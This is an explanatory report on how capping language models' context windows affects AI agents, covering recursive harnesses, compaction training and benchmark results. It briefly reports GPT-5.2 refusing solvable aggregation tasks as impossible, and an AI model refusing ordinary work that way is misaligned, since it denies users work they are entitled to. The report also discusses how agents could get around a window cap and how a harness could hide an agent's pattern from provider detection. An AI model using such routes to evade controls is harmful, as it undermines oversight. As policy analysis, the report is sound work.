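For a model that reasons only inside its window, a cap of 8,192 tokens rules out any task that at some point requires more than 17 kilobytes of memory, including the question, but it doesn't rule out long reasoning. This fits the experiments with chunked reasoning, in which models with the short window still did well on competition mathematics but did worse on large crosswords.

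Even with a capped window, an agent that can write files can do any computation that a longer window would permit, as long as it can find the right part of a file with the few tokens it has. The cap can still make the agent slower and less reliable, because it needs more steps to store and fetch information and can make a mistake at each one. Harnesses already provide this kind of storage, including the notes and searchable history in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

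To restrict such an agent in principle, a developer would have to limit everything it can write to and read back, including files, databases and other copies of the model. That would often stop it from doing its job. A coding agent, for example, has to save its changes to disk.

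## Document analysis and scientific work under a short window

An agent that saves its work to disk needs only a small part of it in the window at any moment. Answering a question about a long report or a collection of papers may require much more, because the answer can depend on any part of the text or on all of it. The harm a cap on the window would do to this kind of work depends mainly on how the evidence is spread across the text.

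### Finding, aggregating and comparing

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) classifies tasks by how the work grows as the text gets longer. A lawyer looking for the termination clause needs one passage, however long the contract is. Counting the complaints about delivery in a file of customer letters requires reading every letter, so the work grows in proportion to the file's length. Finding all the letters that contradict each other can require comparing every letter with every other, so the work can grow with the square of the number of letters.

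Suppose a model has 200 documents of 5,000 tokens each, one million tokens in total, and a window of 32,000 tokens. The window holds six documents and leaves 2,000 tokens for the question and the answer. Reading everything once takes 200 / 6, or 34 windows. Comparing every pair takes far more:

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs

6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs per window

19,900 / 15 = 1,326.7, so at least 1,327 windows

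A simple scheme that splits the documents into groups of three and gives each pair of groups its own window needs 2,211. A tighter cap hurts comparison the most:

| Task | Windows that hold six documents | Windows that hold three documents |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Find one passage | up to 34 | up to 67 |
| Count something across all documents | 34 | 67 |
| Compare every pair | at least 1,327 | at least 6,634 |

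A search can stop as soon as it finds the passage, and a keyword may lead straight to it, but a count has to cover every window, and a mistake in any of them makes the total wrong. A model that counts correctly in 98% of windows gets all 34 right only about half the time.

The 1,327 windows contain about 40 million tokens of input. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the comparison would cost about 400 dollars, while a single reading would cost 10 dollars. Attention requires about the same amount of computation either way. One window of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons between queries and keys, and the 1,327 small windows together require about 600 billion. The extra cost comes from the rest of the model's computation, which grows with the number of tokens.

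People can often avoid comparing whole documents. To find out whether any two contracts offer the same customer different prices, a model can extract the customer and price from each contract in 34 windows, and a short program can compare the entries. This method fails when nobody knows in advance which details will matter, as when one clause unexpectedly changes the meaning of another.

### Scores on finding and on aggregation

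The best current models are very good at finding things in a long text. In OpenAI's MRCR v2 test, the model has to reproduce one of several similar items in a long synthetic conversation, such as the second of several poems on the same topic. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 100.0% on the eight-item version at 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% at 512K to 1M. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

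Success on MRCR doesn't guarantee success at aggregation. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces the OOLONG benchmark, in which most or all of the text matters. Its synthetic part fills a document with short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user ID. The model isn't told the items' categories, so it has to classify them before answering questions about totals, particular users or changes over time. A count that is off by one earns 0.75 points, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75. The other part uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had tallied by hand.

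| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | One episode, 55K | Three episodes, 175K |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

All four models had windows large enough for these texts but did much worse as the texts grew. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but scored lower here than the older GPT-5, largely because it often refused, calling the task impossible or intractable. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct label for every item, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classification wasn't the main difficulty.

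Long documents also left models less room to reason. A 128K-token document made of text messages contains more than 2,000 of them, and writing down a label for each uses much of a model's available output. On 45% of the questions with 256K tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning and returned no answer. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, helped on short texts but made little difference beyond 64K tokens.

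These models are no longer the latest, and newer systems do better by dividing the text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a recursive harness, in which an agent can delegate to other agents, on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions with texts of 1K to 4M tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.22% when it received the full text and 81.36% with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.77% with the same harness. The texts averaged 629K tokens, so many were too long for GPT-5's 272K window. But a small window does not prevent a high score on this test, because its items are independent and a harness can add up the results.

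The D&D transcripts are harder to divide because players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and let it take up to five steps instead of reading the transcript. GPT-5 scored 16 points lower than with direct reading on one episode and 18 points lower on two. This retrieval system was simple, so a better one might close much of the gap.

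*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers more of what people do with long texts. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words, including documents, code repositories, dialogue histories and structured data. At launch, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points above the human baseline. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) lists median lengths ranging from 25,000 words for dialogue histories to 167,000 for code repositories. At about 1.33 tokens per word, that is 33,000 to 222,000 tokens, so a model capped at 32,000 tokens could not read even the median dialogue history whole.

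By September 2026, the benchmark no longer distinguished well between the strongest systems. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy varied less between harnesses on LongBench v2 and synthetic OOLONG than on the paper's own, harder tasks.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues developed a general way to read a text without putting it in the window. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary model in a harness that works as follows:

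1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model the text's length, shows it a short opening passage and explains how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code that searches the text, prints part of it, or splits it up and sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model with a question.
3. The harness runs the code. The results stay in variables, and the model sees only a shortened printout.
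4. The model writes more code, using what it has learned, until it stores an answer in a variable named Final.

A few lines of code can loop over 34 groups of the 200 documents and ask the same question about each group. A few more can loop over pairs of groups and launch 2,211 calls. The main model's window doesn't need to grow with the number of calls, because the answers stay in Python variables. The final answer can also be longer than any window, since the code can assemble it from pieces.

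Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls on individual pieces. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. The compaction agent read the text in order, summarising as it went.

| Task and text length | Reading directly | Compaction | RLM |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Questions about code, 23K–4.2M | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
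| Research questions over 1,000 documents, 6M–11M | 0.0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, 131K | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32K | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

In OOLONG-Pairs, a model must find every pair of entries that meets some condition. The texts are only 32K tokens long, well within GPT-5's window, but reading them directly failed almost completely. A long window doesn't guarantee that a model can compare everything inside it, and capping the window would have made very little difference on this task. Summaries also failed, presumably because they left out details needed for the comparison. When the called copies could make recursive calls, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0.

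On the code questions, some of the texts were too long for GPT-5, which partly explains why reading directly scored low. RLM costs also varied a lot between runs. The typical run cost less than reading directly, but in a few the model kept searching for an answer, which made them expensive. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, made thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

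These experiments didn't impose a short window; GPT-5's instructions put the limit for each call at about 500,000 characters, or roughly 125,000 tokens. The closest test used Qwen3-8B, with a 32K window. It performed poorly as an RLM at first because it wrote poor code. Training it on about 1,000 recorded runs by the larger Qwen3-Coder raised its scores by a median of 28% and, on three of the tasks, brought them close to those of GPT-5 reading directly. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) similarly reports that a trained version of Qwen3.6-35B scored below GPT-5.4 on short synthetic OOLONG texts but matched it above 40K tokens. On a RULER task about the most common words in a text, however, the trained model used a shortcut that lost information, and its accuracy fell as the documents grew.

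### Accuracy and cost on harder tasks

The results depend heavily on the task and the harness. Pham and colleagues built four tasks with this in mind and gave each run a total budget of three million tokens. One task is to find the five pairs of programs that do the same thing among 200 Python programs, which take up about 100K tokens. There are 19,900 possible pairs, as with the 200 documents.

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and cost per question. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent let the model use files and a command line, while ReAct gives it search and reading tools.

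| Task | Reading directly | RLM | Another harness |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Find five people who meet several conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) | OpenCode: 56% ($1.72) |
| Find 15 contradictory memos among 700 | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) | mini-swe-agent: 100% ($0.58) |
| Trace a program through 320 records | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) | OpenCode: 96% ($1.37) |
| Find pairs of equivalent programs | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) | ReAct: 52% ($2.68) |

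Choosing the right harness for each task would give almost the same accuracy as direct reading. It would cost two to three and a half times as much on three of the tasks and half as much on the memos. But a bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. OpenCode found none of the complete sets of program pairs and solved only 10% of the memo questions. Mini-swe-agent had the best average at 68%, compared with 60% for direct reading, but it scored 16 points lower on the search for people.

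A model can look for contradictions among the memos without comparing every pair. Although each contradiction appears only when the model combines several memos, it can read the collection once, record the facts in a table or graph, and check every claim against that record. Python programs are harder to reduce to a few facts, because the difference between "at least" and "more than" can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

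Pham and colleagues limited the total number of tokens, not the window, so a harness could still load large parts of a text at once. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues kept contexts short, commonly at 16K to 50K tokens. They report little or no loss of accuracy across a broad range of tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their long-input tests include LongBench v2, RULER, and questions whose evidence is spread across several financial reports, legal cases or papers. The tests don't include OOLONG or an all-pairs comparison, so the result is most convincing for ordinary questions about documents.

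Belcak and colleagues also measured three open models on rented GPUs and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256K window as with a 16K one. A harness that uses the shorter window can lose this saving if it makes many more calls.

### How the substitute makes a reader more like an agent

A model that reads a contract directly receives the text and returns an answer, whereas a recursive language model (RLM) works in a loop and launches copies of itself, which makes it an agent. Belcak and colleagues point out that storing a long input and giving the model a tool to read it (a command line in their experiments) always turns a long-input task into a long-horizon one.

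A cap meant to restrain agents would therefore encourage law firms and hospitals to use agents for work that doesn't currently need them. If a developer also restricted code execution to stop agents from getting around the cap, document analysis would lose its best substitute for a long context window.

The added risk can be small, because a Python session that holds one document and has no network access gives a model little opportunity to do harm. However, Zhang and colleagues say that guardrails for RLMs remain largely unexplored.

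For simple tasks, the model doesn't need to write its own code, because an engineer can write a fixed loop that sends 34 groups of documents to it and adds up the answers. This handles searches and counts when the question is known in advance. But since the model never decides what to do next, the loop works less well when an early finding determines what to look for later, as in the search for people who meet several conditions. An efficient search would find the rarest condition first, then check the others only for the people who meet it.

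### Evo 2: a million bases and no agency

Some scientific models use long windows without using tools or pursuing a task over time, as an agent does. One example is Evo 2, developed by the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and university collaborators. It treats DNA much as a language model treats text, with each base (one letter of the genetic code) as a token. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on nine trillion base pairs and has a window of one million tokens. It predicts whether a mutation is likely to disrupt a gene, and it generates new DNA sequences, some as long as whole genomes.

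A short context cap would affect only some of these uses. To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the DNA with and without the change, and the surrounding few thousand bases may be enough context. *Beyond the Black Box* used windows of 8,192 bases to score 565 variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a hereditary blood vessel disorder. On the 309 variants with a known classification, Evo 2 scored 0.797 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study didn't test longer windows, so it doesn't show whether they would have improved the result.

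Some design work would also fit in a short window. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a retrospective on the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 designs for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) worked in the laboratory. The researchers modelled them on ΦX174, which has only 11 genes and about 5,400 bases. But a human mitochondrial genome has about 16,600 bases, and a bacterial genome usually has millions. A model with an 8K window could generate these only in pieces, without accounting for how distant parts fit together. DNA has no obvious equivalent of a summary, since changing a single base can matter.

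Evo 2 is not an agent, but a model that designs viruses could be dangerous without acting on its own. For this reason, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes, including animals and plants, out of the training data. It reports that Evo 2's attempts at proteins from dangerous viruses are effectively random. Limiting the context window instead would have worked poorly, since many viral genomes are short.

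### Could an exemption by domain work?

An exemption for models trained only on DNA seems feasible, and a regulator could define it by training data. That would be easy to check for Evo 2, because the Arc Institute has published the dataset, training code and parameters. The exemption would also cover HyenaDNA, another genome model, which *Transformer models in genomics*, a review, describes as having a window of up to one million tokens. An agent could still call such a model as a tool, but a million bases of DNA in Evo 2's window wouldn't help the agent remember its own earlier steps.

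General models are much harder to exempt, because the same model reads contracts, writes software and runs agents. An exemption for "science" would cover many of the agents that a cap is meant to restrain. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as working directly in specialised scientific software to inspect data and explore results. An exemption for "documents" has a similar problem, because the code repository a coding agent works in is a document, and so is an agent's own log.

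A provider could instead exempt one type of use, allowing long inputs only when the model has no tools and gives a single answer. It could enforce this in its own chat application, where it controls the tools. A lawyer could then have the model read a whole contract, while agents would have to work with short windows.

The rule would be much weaker for customers who call the model from their own programs. The provider can't see whether a program executes the returned text as a command. Limiting the length of answers wouldn't help, because the command that ran the billing test in the hypothetical coding agent took only 50 tokens. A provider could look for successive requests that each repeat the previous one and add a little more, as an agent's requests do when its history grows. But people who ask several questions about the same contract produce similar requests, and a harness could rewrite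 the agent's history to avoid the pattern.

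## Agents trained to summarise their own work

At first, harnesses used compaction with models that had not been trained to work from a summary. Developers now train agents on tasks that span several context windows, so that they learn what to record before one window ends and how to continue in the next. The better agents get at this, the less a cap on the window limits the length of the tasks they can complete.

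### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI claims the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI gave no success rate for these runs. A 24-hour run also doesn't establish a 24-hour task horizon, because an agent can spend a day on a task that takes a person an afternoon.

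OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) includes an outside measurement by METR, which put the model's task horizon at a 50% success rate at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 15 minutes (range 65 to 270 minutes). METR considered the improvement in line with the existing trend. METR also had access to a harness with compaction, but in the time available it didn't find that the model did significantly better than with METR's usual harness. Possible reasons are that METR didn't make full use of compaction and that many of its tasks fit in one window, where compaction would make little difference.

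OpenAI's own tests of hacking skills suggest a larger effect. An agent looking for a weakness in a network tries many commands, and their output quickly fills a context window, so OpenAI allowed the model up to ten. The model succeeded at two simulated attacks that GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 had all failed. OpenAI lists the model's ability to handle long tasks among the main reasons it improved at cybersecurity. Irregular, a security company that tested the model without making full use of compaction, found it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. The two sets of tests differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that compaction explains the gap.

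Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, turned on compaction for tasks where at least one attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Scores rose slightly overall but fell in some settings. The launch benchmarks can't isolate the effect because OpenAI also ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort than its predecessor.

### How CompactionRL works

OpenAI's announcement leaves out how the training works. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give a full recipe for training of this kind. They are at Tsinghua University, and three of them did the work as interns at Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Their method runs as follows:

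1. The agent works in a window of 64K or 80K tokens. A step consists of the model's response and the result that comes back, and the harness never separates the two.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the longest permitted response no longer fits. The harness then adds an instruction to the history and has the model write a summary.
3. The instruction repeats the original task. It asks for the user's requests, the files examined or changed, errors and how the agent dealt with them, important decisions, pending work and a possible next step. It also asks for exact commands and error messages where they matter.
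4. The harness opens a new window with the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps word for word.
5. The agent continues. It can compact up to three times, so with an 80K window it can use up to 320K tokens on one task.

The last two steps preserve the most recent state exactly, but they can use much of the context window. For the invented coding agent with the billing software, they would include the module's text, the second test log and the reasoning before each, which total 22,500 tokens of a 32,000-token window. Li and colleagues' harness keeps fewer steps when they don't fit.

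### How the reward reaches the summary

The model earns a reward only for solving the task. Li and colleagues apply that reward to every segment of the attempt, including the summaries. They don't score summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might overlook details the agent later needs. If a summary leaves out a crucial file's path and the attempt fails as a result, training makes similar summaries less likely.

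Delethink gives every token in an attempt the same weight. CompactionRL trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate at each token how much reward the attempt will earn. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after a token, that token probably helped. With r for any reward received at token t and V for the critic's estimate, the change is

δₜ = rₜ + V(next token) − V(this token)

The weight of a token in training is the sum of the changes from that token to the end of its segment, with later ones counting slightly less:

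Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a number just below one. Each segment trains as a separate example with the final reward at its end, which creates a problem for the early ones. A summary from the first window would look as if it had led directly to success, although the agent still had two windows of work to do. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights in a segment by λᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments. They set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5·l), where l is the length of the response. If l is 40,000 tokens, roughly what the model wrote per attempt in training, a summary with 30,000 tokens still to follow keeps

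(1 − 1/60,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.61

of its weight.

Summaries are also much shorter than the work around them. Suppose an attempt has 20,000 tokens of work, a 1,000-token summary and another 15,000 tokens of work. If each segment counted equally, the summary would have a third of the influence on training despite containing less than 3% of the tokens. Li and colleagues therefore give every token equal weight. Without equal token weighting, the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 60.0%, compared with 63.0% without the correction for distance.

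### What the training added

Li and colleagues trained two models. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters and worked in a 64K window. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters and worked in an 80K window. It had already learned from recorded runs by a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

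| Reinforcement learning | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
| --- | :---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | no | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, one window | no | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary, one window | yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries untrained | yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
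| CompactionRL | yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Even without training for it, compaction helped in three of four cases, by two to three points. CompactionRL added another five to seven points and scored highest on both tests with both models. Ordinary training did not reliably prepare models for compaction. It improved Flash's results in a single context window, but Flash did worse than before training when it had to continue from summaries.

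The training takes little compute. For GLM-4.5-Air, it took 23 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours. Z.AI has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so the downloadable model is already trained to work across context windows.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the summary itself matters. They used GLM-4.7-Flash without the new training as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries.

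| Model writing the summaries | SWE-bench Verified | Summaries per attempt |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5 | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash itself | 50.5 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 | 1.13 |

The agent read only about one summary per attempt, yet changing the summariser shifted its score by 6.5 points, or 13 of 200 tasks. Using Qwen3.5-27B's summaries helped Flash almost as much as the whole of CompactionRL did. An operator working under a cap could therefore improve what is carried over by having a second model write the summaries.

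Shrinking the context window lowered the trained GLM-4.5-Air's score less than forbidding compaction did. With compaction, the model solved 66.4% of the SWE-bench tasks with an 80K window, 65.5% with 64K and 63.0% with 32K. Without compaction, it solved 59.1% with 80K. The shorter window may not account for all of the 3.4 points lost at 32K, because with at most three compactions, the total budget also fell from 320K tokens to 128K.

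The researchers also trained the same model without compaction in a 160K window, which they considered long enough to hold a whole attempt. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, less than CompactionRL with half the window. However, CompactionRL could use twice as many tokens in total, so this doesn't prove that a summary is better than the full history. The CompactionRL model had become good at working with compaction in particular, and when tested without it in a 160K window, it scored only 61.8% on SWE-bench.

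### ReSum: one agent under five window limits

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, comes closest to directly testing a cap on an agent's context window. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and their agents answer questions by searching the web. A typical question describes a painter by his father's illness, his five children and his later relationships, and asks for a literary work based on his life. The agent may have to read dozens of pages before it can connect the clues.

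The researchers tested Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters and a window of up to 128K tokens, with five window sizes up to that limit. In one version, the attempt ended when the window was full. In the other, a separate model called ReSumTool-30B summarised the history, and the agent continued from only the question and the summary. The limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) rose with the window size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, and on its Chinese counterpart.

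| Window | Tool calls allowed | BrowseComp, no summaries | BrowseComp, summaries | Chinese version, no summaries | Chinese version, summaries |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 32K | 40 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| 48K | 60 | 32.8 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| 64K | 80 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| 96K | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
| 128K | 120 | 42.2 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 46.6 |

Without summaries, lowering the context cap from 128K to 32K reduced this agent's BrowseComp score by 14.5 points, or about a third. Summaries recovered just under half of that loss. On the Chinese questions, the loss was only 4.5 points, and the agent scored higher with summaries at 48K than without them at 128K.

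The test probably understates how far summaries can make up for a capped window, because the agent with the smallest window also had the fewest tool calls. At 32K it could make 40, a third of the number allowed at 128K, and summarising doesn't raise that limit. With 120 calls, it might have come much closer to the 128K result. Summaries also had fewer opportunities to help at 128K, because the tool-call limit grew slightly less than the window did. An attempt fills the window before it runs out of calls only if its steps average more than 800 tokens at 32K (32,000 / 40) or 1,067 at 128K (128,000 / 120).

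Other experiments in the study show that an agent's score depends on how the harness shortens the history. WebSailor-30B, an agent with a fixed 32K window, answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions without any shortening and 10.3% when the harness dropped everything but the latest 22K tokens. It answered 16.0% with summaries by ReSumTool-30B and 18.8% with summaries by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers made ReSumTool-30B by training an existing model on about 9,000 examples of good summaries. With summaries by the untrained version, the agent answered only 12.2%. Larger models didn't always summarise better, as the agent answered 13.7% with summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

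Wu and colleagues then trained the agents to continue from summaries, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. Unlike CompactionRL, this training left the summariser unchanged. WebSailor-30B's score on the Chinese questions rose from 24.1% to 33.3%, and its BrowseComp score from 16.0% to 18.3%. The training took about one and a half times as long as ordinary training because attempts no longer ended when the context window filled up.

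### The same budget in smaller windows

In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) varied the size of an agent's context window while keeping the total tokens per task fixed at 128K. They divided this total into two windows of 64K, four of 32K or eight of 16K. The agent was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that they had trained with compaction in a 32K window.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the search test with a fixed collection of documents, the agent trained to summarise answered 60 to 63% of the questions at all three window sizes. Another copy, trained and tested in a single 128K window without compaction, answered 63.8%. Cutting the window to an eighth lowered the trained agent's score by at most about four points. The copy trained at 128K did much worse when a short window forced it to summarise.

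Software repair was harder to split across context windows. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent with compaction scored 51.1% with a 32K window, while the copy with a single 128K window scored 55.5%. The model is small and there were only 150 search questions, so these results may not hold for larger agents. They are still better evidence about the effect of capping the window than ReSum's results, because only the window changed.

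Part of the agent's success comes from an additional training signal. CompactionRL judges a summary by whether the task eventually succeeds. Jiang and colleagues also check whether the agent behaves as it would have done with its full history. For every token the agent writes between one compaction and the next, they compute two sets of probabilities for that token, one from the summary and one from the history it replaced. The difference, added up over all these tokens, is

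D = Σ KL( P(token | summary, text since) ‖ P(token | full history, text since) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge. A summary with a low D gets more credit. Each of the agent's later tokens also gets credit, equal to the logarithm of its probability given the full history divided by its probability given the summary. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 gets log 2, or about +0.69, so the agent learns to act as if it still had the full history.

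With the task reward alone, the same model scored 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified at 32K. With the extra signal, both scores rose by more than four points and the agent made fewer tool calls.

A harness can also condense the history one subtask at a time. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to open a separate branch for a subtask and keep only a short summary of the outcome when it returns. On research and software tasks, the agent matched or outperformed agents that kept their full history, with an active context a tenth of the size.

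### Notes and searchable history in Codex

Each new summary replaces the history before it, so the agent can't recover a detail that one summary omits, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI introduced a different method in Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. Earlier windows also remain searchable, so Astra can search the original messages and tool outputs for a requirement or test result that it never wrote down.

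The feature was experimental at launch, and users had to switch it on in a settings file. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes two further parts, a token budget that limits the size of the active context and a function that opens a fresh window while keeping the notes and history. If that description is right, Codex in effect caps its own window and relies on stored text to make up for the limit.

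In the classification by Cui and colleagues, adding searchable history to summaries moves an agent from constant memory to memory that can grow with the task. An agent in its tenth 32K window would have perhaps a thousand tokens about the previous nine if it relied on summaries alone, but with searchable history it can retrieve any part of the roughly 288,000 tokens they contained. It still has to realise that something is missing and think of the right search, which it would not have to do with a longer window.

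### How much long-context training compaction needs

A model has to read a history before it can summarise it, so it must use its context window well. That window is up to 80K tokens in CompactionRL and 32K in RECAP's main experiment. The length the model must handle depends on the window, not the task. A developer under a 32K cap would therefore need a model that reads 32K tokens reliably, which the cap allows.

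Some methods need a longer context during training than the agent's own window. To judge a summary, RECAP computes probabilities from the full history followed by everything the agent writes until the next compaction. For an agent with a 32K window, the two together can approach 64K tokens. A strict cap on training length would force the developer to give such an agent a smaller window. CompactionRL does not need the extra length, because each segment fits in the agent's own window.

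In ReSum, a 72-billion-parameter model extracts the relevant evidence from each web page, so the agent never has to fit the whole page into its window. A cap on the agent alone would not affect that model or the separate summariser.

All of these studies began with models that had already trained on long sequences. Tongyi-DeepResearch supports 128K tokens, and the researchers ran Qwen3.5-4B at 128K and GLM-4.5-Air at 160K. This earlier training may have made the models better at deciding what belongs in a summary, and nobody has tested how well a model without it would learn to compact. But long-context training wasn't sufficient. GLM-4.7-Flash after ordinary training and the Qwen copy trained at 128K both did badly when they had to work from summaries, because they lacked practice at it.

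Agents can practise long tasks without training on long sequences. In CompactionRL, one reward can cover 320K tokens of work, although no training sequence is longer than 80K. A cap on sequence length would therefore do little to prevent this practice, contrary to what Epoch AI's argument about longer training attempts suggested. An effective limit would have to apply to the total number of tokens in all the windows that share a reward.

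## What agents lose and gain when their history is compressed

An agent trained to summarise its own work can do almost as well in a short context window as in a long one, but even a good summary leaves things out. Some of these are details the agent needs to finish its task, but a summary can also drop things the agent can finish without, such as the user's rules about how to do the work. Several groups measured both kinds of loss in 2026.

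### Interrupting runs that had succeeded

To see how much a summary costs an agent, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, replaced the history of agents that were on course to succeed. Their 200 tasks consist of 79 web searches from BrowseComp, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench and 25 workspace tasks, which involve working with files and tools, from an internal test. The method has four steps:

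1. An agent attempts each task three times. The researchers keep only the tasks it solves every time, and save one successful run of each.
2. They stop the saved run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. The model under test then shortens the history to 10% of its length in characters, while the original instructions stay word for word.
3. The agent resumes from the same point, with the files as it had left them and the short history in place of the long one. It may take only as many further actions as the saved run needed from there.
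4. The agent continues from each summary three times.

Only the model writing the summaries changed. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the searches and repairs, and GPT-5.5 Codex did all the workspace tasks. The researchers had each summariser revise its draft until it was close to the target length, with a limit of 30 calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with five of the twelve summarisers and the average for all twelve.

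| Model writing the summary | Search | Software repair | Workspace | All tasks |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2 | 74.2 | 32.0 | 56.7 |

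The agents had solved each of these tasks in all three attempts with their full history, but they completed about two thirds with the best model's summaries.

These figures probably overstate the damage compaction does in practice. More than 90% of the failures came from agents running out of actions, and an agent with its full history might also sometimes need more actions than the saved run did. The histories were also shorter than those a harness would normally compact. A whole software repair averaged 8,800 tokens, so a summary after the first quarter was only about 230 tokens long.

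The researchers measured accuracy only at the 10% ratio. In a separate test with three of the models, they asked for summaries 5% to 80% as long as the history and checked only the length. The models came close to targets of up to 20%, but often fell short of higher ones. On workspace histories, which averaged about 272,000 characters, the median summary kept 12 to 14% of the text whether the target was 20% or 80%. A harness that asks for a longer summary therefore may not get a much fuller record.

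### Work stored outside the window

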